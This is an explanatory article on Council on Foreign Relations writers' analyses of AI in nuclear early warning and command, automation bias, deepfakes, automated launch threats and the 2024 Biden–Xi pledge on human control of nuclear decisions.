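# The Council on Foreign Relations on AI, Nuclear Stability and Autonomous Weapons

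## The Council, its authors and how a nuclear launch decision is made

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American think tank, membership organisation and publisher with offices in New York and Washington. It was founded in 1921 and has published the magazine *Foreign Affairs* since 1922, according to its *About CFR* page. In recent years, several people who work there or write for the magazine have examined how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect nuclear deterrence and war more generally. They ask whether software should help judge whether a missile attack is under way, what a promise of human control over nuclear weapons is worth, and which rules should govern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention.

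None of this is a CFR view, because the council "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy", according to its *Living Our Values* statement. Its think tank has more than eighty full-time and adjunct fellows, who publish under their own names. The editors of *Foreign Affairs*, the council's magazine, invite pitches and unsolicited manuscripts, so an essay there may come from somebody with no post at CFR. The rule against institutional positions also covers the council as a publisher, so either kind of article is properly credited to its author.

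Three of the four people whose names recur in this work have worked in the same Pentagon office, the one for force development and emerging capabilities. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and CFR's senior fellow for technology and innovation, ran it as deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, according to his 21st Century China Center profile. While there, he wrote the US political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. Erin Dumbacher, CFR's Stanton nuclear security senior fellow, worked in the same office. According to her CFR profile, she drafted the 2024 commitment between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on AI and nuclear weapons. Lauren Kahn was a research fellow in CFR's programs on defense and cyberspace policy before she moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).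 Her CSET profile also lists an assignment to that Pentagon office, and she still writes for CFR with Horowitz.

According to his Council on Foreign Relations profile, Chris McGuire coordinated policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, and has also been the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia nuclear arms control.

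This background is useful because these authors know what officials meant by their commitments. But Horowitz and Dumbacher are now commenting on texts they wrote themselves, which is a reason to read their analysis with some care. Dumbacher discloses her part in the Biden–Xi commitment in her CFR article on launch authority.

### From a missile launch to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version comprises 250 separate systems, which the armed services added piecemeal over decades. It must meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications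 (NC3) Operations*, describe as "always/never". A genuine order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

Computers have been part of this machinery since the 1950s, so it matters which kind of software does which job. Older automation follows rules written by programmers, such as sounding an alarm if a heat signal passes a set threshold. An engineer can read such a rule and work out why the alarm sounded. A machine-learning system derives its own rule from examples, such as thousands of recorded rocket plumes, and often nobody can state that rule in words. Any gaps in the examples also affect the rule, and here the gap is very large because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack.

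Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions and propose courses of action. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the shortage of data on nuclear crises pushes developers towards these models, though many experts doubt the models' advice under pressure.

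The American sequence begins with early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect and assess a possible missile attack. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile in mid-flight. Operators want two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar, before they tell the president that an attack is happening.

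Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined the 2011 rules for identifying and reporting launches issued by US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced them. Staff must first distinguish a launch from aurora, solar glare and interference, then judge whether it threatens anyone, then report the result. The drafters conceded that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept very few false reports of an attack on the United States, but they accept more for short-range missiles in a regional war in order to get reports faster.

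Machine learning could help here by sorting and combining signals. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect this use to cut false alarms and speed up confirmation. But the two-sensor check is valuable because infrared satellites and radars tend to fail for different reasons, and a single model that processes data from both could bring back a shared source of error.

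An early-warning team in Colorado then has three minutes to decide whether the missile is real, according to a broadcast carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017). AI could compare the track with past launches or give the alarm a confidence level. Better filtering here would be very useful. Blair (2018) wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that even the worst close calls of the Cold War never reached the president. In the decade or so before 2018, however, a growing number of missile launches led the military to alert presidents to ambiguous threats multiple times. Dumbacher considers early warning one of the few parts of the US system where AI is likely to be used, and sees getting good training data as the difficulty.

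If the alarm stands, the Pentagon's command centre sets up an emergency conference call with the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. The head of Strategic Command explains the options, which the president also has on paper in the satchel known as the "football". Blair reported that this briefing may be as short as thirty seconds, and that in exercises and real incidents key advisers often failed to join the call in time.

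AI would enter the conference as a decision support system, which is software that analyses information or recommends actions to people but is not itself a weapon. It could also affect the decision without being used in the conference. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, worries that the output of language models used in ordinary intelligence work could influence a briefing without the president knowing. He called the models of the time too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for such use. Brittleness is the complaint most likely to become outdated as models improve. His practical proposal, which does not depend on models being brittle, is that analysts should have to disclose any generative AI behind an assessment that feeds into nuclear options.

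The decision to launch belongs to the president alone. Advisers may object, but the Congressional Research Service explains that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Analysts it cites estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, and Blair estimated six minutes or less. US policy keeps a human in the loop at this point, which means a person must take a required step before the action goes ahead. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review extended the requirement to all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision.

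That wording is broader than a ban on machines giving the order, which would do little good by itself. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias, and a president with six minutes cannot check much. The president could make every formal decision and still depend entirely on software's account of events.

To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". Verifying the code takes seconds, and officers in the Pentagon then need a couple of minutes to format and transmit a message shorter than a tweet. The message contains the war plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missile crews check it against codes in their own safe. By Blair's account, as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines would need about fifteen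 minutes to launch theirs, and bombers would need about eight hours to get near their targets.

Older safeguards at this end were physical. According to the National Park Service, two officers at one Cold War Minuteman missile site had to turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment, and the launch also needed a "vote" from another control centre or an aircraft. AI could help here by routing messages around damaged or jammed links, and Saltini and colleagues also foresee software that updates target lists as a crisis develops.

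An intercontinental missile from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast takes about half that. The American launch procedure takes nearly fifteen minutes: three for the warning team, half a minute for briefing, six for deliberation and five to launch the silo missiles. This excludes the time satellites need to detect the enemy launch and the time it takes to get everybody on the line. There is therefore enough time for the procedure in a Russian land-based attack, with some to spare, but hardly enough in a close-range submarine attack.

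It is unclear from outside how much AI the system already contains. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration has begun. They cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and a statement by General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, that AI was central to modernising NC3. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, although he expected it to reach neighbouring systems. The laboratory projects are weak evidence either way, because testing a model on nuclear research questions is very different from connecting it to a warning centre. Cotton's statements are stronger evidence. He spoke of using AI for data processing and decision support, with human judgement final, which is roughly where Dumbacher also expects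 AI to appear. She adds in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that most current upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and involve no machine learning.

### Why the clock matters

The decision is rushed because of launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. The reason for launching this early is that missiles in silos and the command network may not survive the first strike. The alternative is to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which requires nuclear weapons that survive it. This is called second-strike capability, and the United States relies for it mainly on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find.

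Both bear on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. A state that trusts its second strike can afford to wait. A state that doubts it has reason to fire early. (Su and colleagues also require that no state has an incentive to build up its arsenal, a wider definition than many writers use.)

Dumbacher stresses that no rule obliges an American president to launch on warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces could ride out an attack and still retaliate. Blair thought the freedom to wait was largely theoretical. He described exercises in which commanders pressed the president to decide at once, and quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said the military had never accepted riding out an attack at the operational level. Defenders of the option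 to launch on warning reply that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence.

Blair was campaigning to abolish the posture, and outsiders cannot check his account of the exercises, but Butler had run the forces in question. It seems that a president can wait, but that the procedure discourages it. This matters a great deal for AI, because a president who launches on warning may be acting on an error by a sensor or its software that waiting would have revealed within half an hour, when nothing landed.

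### Murray's 2018 case for human control

Lori Esposito Murray made an early case at CFR for keeping machines out of the launch decision. She had been President Clinton's special adviser on the Chemical Weapons Convention and worked on arms control at CFR as an adjunct senior fellow. In *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, first published in Defense News in 2018, she argued that the United States was in an AI arms race with China and Russia and that AI was most dangerous in nuclear command. She wanted a central principle of nuclear command to be that machine learning should "enhance — not replace" human decision-making. She also called for public and private funding to study military uses of AI that might improve stability, including early warning and arms control verification, but acknowledged that their value was still unknown.

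Murray used Soviet history from David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* to answer readers in 2018 who might have dismissed an automatic launch system as fantasy. In the early 1980s, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system in which a computer alone would order retaliation if an American first strike killed the Kremlin leadership. They eventually deployed a nearly automatic system, in which a few lower-ranking duty officers deep underground would make the decision, relying on data indicating that the leadership was dead. Moscow kept the system secret from Washington, so it could not have deterred an American attack.

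The episode shows that a nuclear power seriously considered handing over the launch decision but did not do it. Murray does not explain why, so the case gives little reason to expect other governments to make the same choice. It also exposes a weakness in her own principle, because the duty officers were humans in the loop, but in their bunker they had only the system's data and could hardly have known if it was wrong.

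A defender of the Soviet design could add that leaders who were sure of retaliation had less need to launch on warning. Murray doesn't mention this possible benefit. The Soviet plan was for a machine meant to act on conditions its builders had set, so it doesn't show how often, or in what way, a modern learning system would misread a crisis.

Her second, better-known episode took place in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, received repeated computer warnings of an American missile attack. He had a few minutes to decide, judged the warnings false and did not report them to his superiors. He explained his decision to the magazine *Der Spiegel* in 2010, saying, "We are wiser than the computers. We created them." Su and colleagues attribute the alarm to a malfunction in Oko, the Soviet Union's partially automated early-warning system.

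Petrov worked at the assessment stage, well below anyone with authority to launch, and used his judgement to stop an error before it reached the leaders. A rule requiring human control over only the final launch decision would not have protected that judgement. War might not have broken out even if he had passed the warning on, because his superiors would still have had to believe it and act.

One officer's good decision is also weak evidence of how people in general would act. The same scepticism would have been disastrous if the attack had been real, and another officer on duty that night might have believed the warning. Petrov doubted a system he had reason to think was crude. Officers may find it much harder to doubt a modern system that has been right thousands of times, and its rare mistakes may look more plausible than Oko's did. But a better system might never have raised the alarm.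 The 1983 case cannot show which effect is larger.

Murray wanted Washington to revive strategic stability talks with Beijing and Moscow and to put automated launch on the agenda, so that such plans did not return "whether secretly or as a form of deterrence". Talks can produce a promise, but her Soviet example shows how hard it would be to verify. The United States did not know about the Soviet system while it was being built, and an outside government would have just as much trouble seeing whether a rival's software had taken over the duty officers' job.

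## Whether AI makes nuclear war more likely

American policy leaves the decision to launch nuclear weapons to the president, but it cannot guarantee that the information the president receives is true. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes two ways AI could persuade leaders that an attack has begun when it has not.

### Two routes to a false alarm

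The first risk is a false alarm. Software that interprets satellite or radar data could report an attack that is not happening. The officers on duty would have to judge, as Petrov did, whether the warning was real, but they could not inspect how the software had produced it. Dumbacher calls such an error a hallucination, a term usually used for false information generated by language models. A system that analyses infrared images would more likely misclassify a real event, such as a space launch, as a missile attack. Engineers can count those errors and adjust the alarm threshold, but errors are much harder to quantify when a language model summarises a dozen conflicting reports.

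Deepfakes, which are convincingly altered videos, images or recordings, are the second way AI could make nuclear war more likely. When American sensors detect a threat, officials compare the data with other sources, including foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media. A deepfake could appear among those sources or reach the president directly by phone. Dumbacher suggests that a president who had watched one might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. She cites a 2022 deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and a 2023 one of Vladimir Putin announcing full mobilisation.

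Those cases show that fakes spread in wartime, but not that any leader has acted on one. A fake video also produces no heat signal or radar track, so it could not pass the two-sensor check by itself. It would be more dangerous if the sensors detected a real launch and the video made that launch look hostile. The sensor check also does not protect against a president who decides to strike first.

Shanahan, the retired general, shares this concern. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), he said the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, more than from AI with authority over the weapons. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin similarly argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that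 current systems could amplify people's blind spots and bury them in information during a crisis.

### The problem of rare attacks

No recordings of real nuclear missile attacks exist, so Dumbacher expects that developers would have to train a detection system on missile tests, space-tracking records and simulated examples. They would also have to stop it from reporting more confidence than it should.

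Because real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the software is very accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software examines 10,000 harmless heat signals a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1% in any year, and that the software would detect 99% of real attacks. It would then produce an average of one false alarm a year and 0.0099 true ones (0.01 × 0.99). The chance that any given alarm is real would be 0.0099 ÷ 1.0099, or about 1%.

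The table compares some changes to this system. In the last two rows, a radar check follows the software and confirms 99% of real attacks.

| Set-up (invented numbers) | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1 | about 1% |
| Software with a tenth of the errors | 0.1 | about 9% |
| Original software, and a radar that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 | 0.001 | about 91% |
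| Original software, and a radar that wrongly confirms half of the false alarms | 0.5 | about 2% |

An independent second source helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the software, but most of the benefit disappears if both sources tend to make the same mistakes. This supports Dumbacher's warning against using AI to fuse data sources for speed.

The calculation is crude. A large attack would produce hundreds of signals at once, and these would be harder to mistake for glare than a single signal. An attack is also more likely during a crisis, so an alarm would be more credible then.

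Engineers also have some relevant data, because harmless launches are common enough for them to measure false alarms. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 harmless signals without an error, or three years of data in this example. But most of that data would come from ordinary years, without the jamming, decoys and conventional missiles of a war between nuclear powers. Peacetime data also can't show how often the software would miss a real attack.

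### Whether officers would doubt the machine

An officer who had done this arithmetic would be suspicious of almost every alarm, but automation bias makes people more inclined to trust them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those participants did worse than people without the aid, missing events it failed to point out and following its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. Horowitz also cites the American Patriot missile crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 after their tracking system misidentified the planes.

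Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointments may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. The Union Army's generals made that mistake in the American Civil War, when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones. In nuclear warning, officers who made the same mistake might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. He expects trust to match performance eventually, as people gain experience.

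His remedy is training and growing everyday familiarity with AI. He and Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to be overconfident in it. Training would probably help, but early-warning work gives officers little chance to learn how far to trust the software. A pilot sees within minutes whether the autopilot was right, while a warning officer may serve a whole career without a real attack and so never learn how the software behaves during one.

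### What Dumbacher would forbid, and the case for using more AI

Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command and control, because she thinks the risks of error and deception outweigh the benefits. She argues that AI tools should not replace the operators who report incoming missiles, and that participants in the emergency conference should consider only verified, unaltered data. She would allow AI and automation in cybersecurity, business processes, analytics and simple tasks such as switching on backup power. Outside the nuclear system she accepts many more uses, including ship maintenance schedules, translation and comparing photographs of bombers parked on airfields.

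She also wants intelligence agencies to label machine-generated material, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already does, and to train staff to check whatever they cannot immediately verify. She wants the United States and China to set up a crisis hotline. She suggests that Congress or the president might also require consultation with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or a waiting period in which intelligence staff validate the information behind it.

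It is unclear how much automation her ban would allow. She calls early warning off limits, but also writes that efforts to confirm a launch should remain "only partially automated", which implies that some automation is acceptable. Presumably she would keep the older rule-based software and exclude machine learning, or at least keep it out of any job that a trained person does now.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, would judge uses of AI case by case. He sees opportunities in planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety (keeping weapons safe, secure and reliable), provided that developers give priority to minimising catastrophic risks and people still exercise judgement in critical decisions. He and Dumbacher seem to differ most over nuclear planning, since it is a core function of command and control. The case for AI in planning is fairly good, because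 staff write war plans long before a crisis and have months to find mistakes, whereas they have only minutes to find a mistake in a warning.

AI could also help in early warning. Horowitz points out that tired or badly trained people make mistakes too. Software that recognised a launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. If it halved the American warning team's three minutes, the president would gain ninety seconds, which is a lot when there are six minutes or less to deliberate.

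Dumbacher argues that the United States does not need to save those seconds. Its second-strike forces would survive an attack, so "accuracy should take precedence over speed". This argument is strong for a country with submarines at sea, provided that the president feels free to wait, but much weaker for a state that fears losing its whole arsenal in the first strike. A compromise would be to use software as evidence against an alarm but never as one of the two sources that confirm an attack. The software's false positives could then do little harm. Its errors might still lead a country to dismiss a real attack, but a country able to retaliate afterwards can survive that mistake better than launching on a false alarm.

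Shanahan objects that a ban on AI inside the nuclear system would not keep it out of nuclear decisions, because hundreds of conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed information into those decisions. He worries that small errors could spread from one model to the next until they distort the information that reaches top leaders. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and weapon safety. For everything else, he wants the armed forces to study how each system might influence a nuclear decision and to prohibit AI where the combined effects are bad enough. He is especially wary of AI agents, which take actions across networks without waiting for a person.

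His argument shows a gap in Dumbacher's list. She permits software that compares airfield photographs, but it could affect a nuclear decision, because bombers leaving their usual parking places are a classic sign that a country is preparing for war. Labelling would help only if somebody read the label in time. In the slide presentation *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) raised the extreme case of a president who learns about events only from screens driven by GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. Neither a ban on AI in warning centres nor a rule about the launch order would prevent that.

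### Submarines, mobile missiles and command networks

AI could also make war more likely by working well, if it helped one state find another's nuclear weapons and made the other less confident that it could launch a second strike. Horowitz describes how drones could watch the trucks that carry mobile missiles while algorithms combined images from many sources almost in real time. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could also detect submarines on their way to patrol.

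He doubts that either would be enough. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country at the same moment, send the positions to its forces and hit the launchers before they moved. Submarines would also be hard to track, because underwater drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and radio signals travel badly through seawater. Covering even the known chokepoints would take a huge number of sensors. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy assessed the threat to submarines, mobile missiles and command networks in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and they were also sceptical that AI would give any state a dependable disarming strike.

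A defender with many launchers has the advantage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and that the attempts are independent. On average five launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6%. Few leaders would start a war on those odds. A small arsenal is much more exposed, because the same attacker facing only five launchers would have a 77% chance of destroying all five.

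Horowitz acknowledges that part of this reassurance depends on how quickly technology advances. To show how uncertain forecasts are, he cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers predicted, on average, that an algorithm capable of mathematical research was about forty-five years away. AI systems were already doing such research by 2026. Software for finding submarines may therefore arrive sooner than he assumes, though it would not increase the battery capacity of drones.

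Fear of AI could also do damage before the technology works. Shanahan warns that merely believing a rival is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. A government that wrongly believed its submarines had become detectable would feel the same pressure as one that was right.

If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may worry about losing their headquarters and communications before they can make a considered decision. They might adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already account for rapid conventional defeat. He concedes that the problem is worse where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, since an attack on one would also endanger the other.

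### Does a secure arsenal make states more careful?

Horowitz therefore predicts that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, other things being equal. A secure state gains little from an automated response and has a lot to lose from an accident, while a state that fears a disarming attack may accept a less reliable system if it is faster. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States.

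The prediction is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and strategic stability. Russia does not fit the prediction well, because it has a very large arsenal, yet Putin announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, later named Poseidon, in 2018. The prediction depends on a state doubting its second strike, but Horowitz explains Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons by its conventional weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, say Russia designed its new delivery systems, including underwater drones, to get around missile defences, which fits the prediction better.

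If that is right, American policy affects how cautious other countries will be. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, the institute that Horowitz directs, describes a world with three nuclear "peers" and no successor to New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. The United States is also building the "Golden Dome" missile defence. A system that might stop the few missiles left after a first strike would make rivals less confident that they could retaliate and, on Horowitz's reasoning, make risky uses of AI more attractive to them.

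Factors other than confidence in retaliation also influence these choices. Horowitz adds that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own officers, who might refuse an order to launch. He and Joshua Schwartz, of Carnegie Mellon University, identify another motive that could tempt even a state with a secure arsenal.

### Automation as a way to make threats

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that the first can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automated launch system could make a nuclear threat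 believable in the same way. The prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

They tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted, and said whether they would support British military action despite the threat.

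The researchers randomly assigned each member of the public one version to read. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were so few MPs. The second public survey used milder wording and no longer stated that a computer would make the final decision. The table shows the effect of automation in each sample.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for military action | Fear of an accidental launch |
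|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | lower | over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | higher | no significant change | higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | no significant change (about 39% in both versions) | about 9 points lower | no significant change |

In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed military action when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, automation did not make the public see Russia as significantly more threatening or want higher military spending.

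In their August 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first survey clearly found both effects. Oddly, the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking a Russian launch any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. They also acknowledge that the lack of an effect on credibility suggests that the incentives to automate are somewhat limited.

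Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed a major practical obstacle. A real government would have to prove this to its enemies, who would suspect a bluff or a hidden override. Leaders may be reluctant to try because, as Horowitz argues elsewhere, they generally want to keep control over escalation.

Even so, the results are some reason for concern, because a leader might be tempted by a modest advantage and underestimate the danger. In the first survey, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported military action, depending on the version. If NATO took such action, a working automated system would fire. It might also fire if NATO did nothing, because its trigger is the kind of early-warning system that worries Dumbacher. With the invented figures used earlier, the software alone would raise about one false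 alarm a year, and no officer would be there to question it.

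## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement and what followed

A government that has publicly promised to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons would find it awkward to threaten an automated launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a promise when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House (2024) readout reported that both men had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima*, published the next day by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), gave the pledge in the same words. The matching wording is some evidence that both governments accepted the pledge, because each writes its own account of a summit and can omit what it dislikes. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to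 a White House (2024) transcript.

### The path to Lima

The Western nuclear powers had already made similar commitments. Britain promised in a June 2022 defence policy paper to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control. That summer the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing to human control of every action critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to make the same commitment.

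Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had also brought former officials and scholars together for unofficial talks on AI and national security. Participants in such talks can try out ideas that would commit a government if a serving diplomat proposed them. It is hard to know how much of the Lima wording came from them.

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. In his CFR essay *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire writes that the meeting went badly. By his account, the Americans sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about US export controls on AI chips. McGuire was a National Security Council official at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he also worked for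 one of the two governments. Six months after the meeting, China nonetheless agreed to the nuclear pledge.

### What the pledge leaves out

The pledge is one short sentence in the American readout and part of a sentence in the Chinese account. AI comes up only in the surrounding text, which includes a call by both leaders for prudence in developing military AI.

Summaries of the pledge tend to strengthen it. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) described an agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire goes further and writes that a human would always make the decision. "Human control over" a decision is looser than that. A president who in peacetime set the conditions for an automatic launch, and who could switch the system off, might claim to control the decision. McGuire may well be right about what the negotiators meant,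 but the wording allows either reading.

Neither government defined "human control" or "the decision", and neither readout applies the pledge to early warning or decision support systems. If software reported an attack, ranked the options and recommended one, a leader who approved it ninety seconds later would comply with the pledge. The Soviet arrangement that Murray described, in which duty officers in a bunker relied on a machine's data, would also comply. Washington's 2022 commitment with Britain and France is stricter than its pledge with Beijing because it also covers the actions that inform a decision.

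The statement's omission of early warning matters more for China than it once would have. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launch on warning, supported by new satellites and radars. China is still building its warning network and can include machine learning from the start, whereas the United States would have to add it to decades-old equipment.

The statement also has no provision for verification, and it is hard to see how verification would work. Satellites can count missile silos, but the difference between a launch system that waits for a person and one that does not may be a few lines of code, which the owner could change after inspectors left. Inspectors would also learn how to disrupt the network, so any government would have good reason to keep them out.

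The pledge has some use even though nobody can check it. Officials who oppose an automated system can quote their own leader against it. The pledge also makes the kind of threat that Schwartz and Horowitz studied politically riskier, since announcing an automated system would openly break it. But it does very little to prevent a secret system like the Soviet one.

The statement also covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. Dumbacher, who drafted the commitment, wants all nine to make it. Russia's absence matters most because of the size of its arsenal and its history with automated retaliation.

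### The American law

Congress added its own text five weeks after Lima, in the annual defence act that Biden signed on 23 December 2024. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* contains a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force, and a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It includes no prohibition, penalty or reporting duty, so it is weaker than the requirement of human control that people often describe it as. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied federal money for any autonomous system able to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

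The policy statement lists three ways AI might damage the safeguards: through the functioning of the weapons, through the validation of messages from commanders, and by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The last phrase refers to the people who carry out an order, such as the missile crews. Congress assumed that the president would make the decision. Like the Biden–Xi pledge, the section places no limit on the software that informs the president.

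Congress was fairly optimistic about AI near the nuclear system. In its statement of opinion, it listed opportunities to use AI tools to strengthen the security of early warning networks, to help with planning and to model how weapons function. Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning, but she accepts it for cybersecurity, so she and Congress may agree if Congress meant defending the networks against hackers. Congress also asked for particular care that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

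### McGuire's case for pressure

Before Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire argued against expecting the pledge to be the first of several agreements on AI. He called it "sensible and important", but he thought nuclear use was "likely a class of one" because he saw no other military capability for which the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. This is plausible, since a leader gains little by giving a computer the power to start a nuclear war, while software that finds targets or breaks into networks is useful every day.

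He expects wider agreements to fail mainly because of China. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI, and thinks it treats safety talks as a way to get technology because it believes it can catch up. His main evidence is the Geneva meeting. He adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that China's leaders never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Before that crisis, he writes, Washington and Moscow had made no progress in nuclear negotiations, but nine months after it they had agreements on a hotline and on nuclear testing.

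This history is a little oversimplified, because the United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on nuclear limits without a near-disaster. Both signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent. But neither had much to lose in Antarctica, and the Lima pledge probably came about for a similar reason.

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude:

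- Loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it then keeps its agreements and does not use its new AI against the United States.
- Tighten export controls in a "maximum pressure" campaign, while holding talks that cover AI safety and nothing else.
- Keep the present policy and wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating.

He chooses to put pressure on China. Chinese firms can buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American chipmaking technology, and he would close all of these routes. He thinks this could extend the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, because China was set to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms in the year he wrote.

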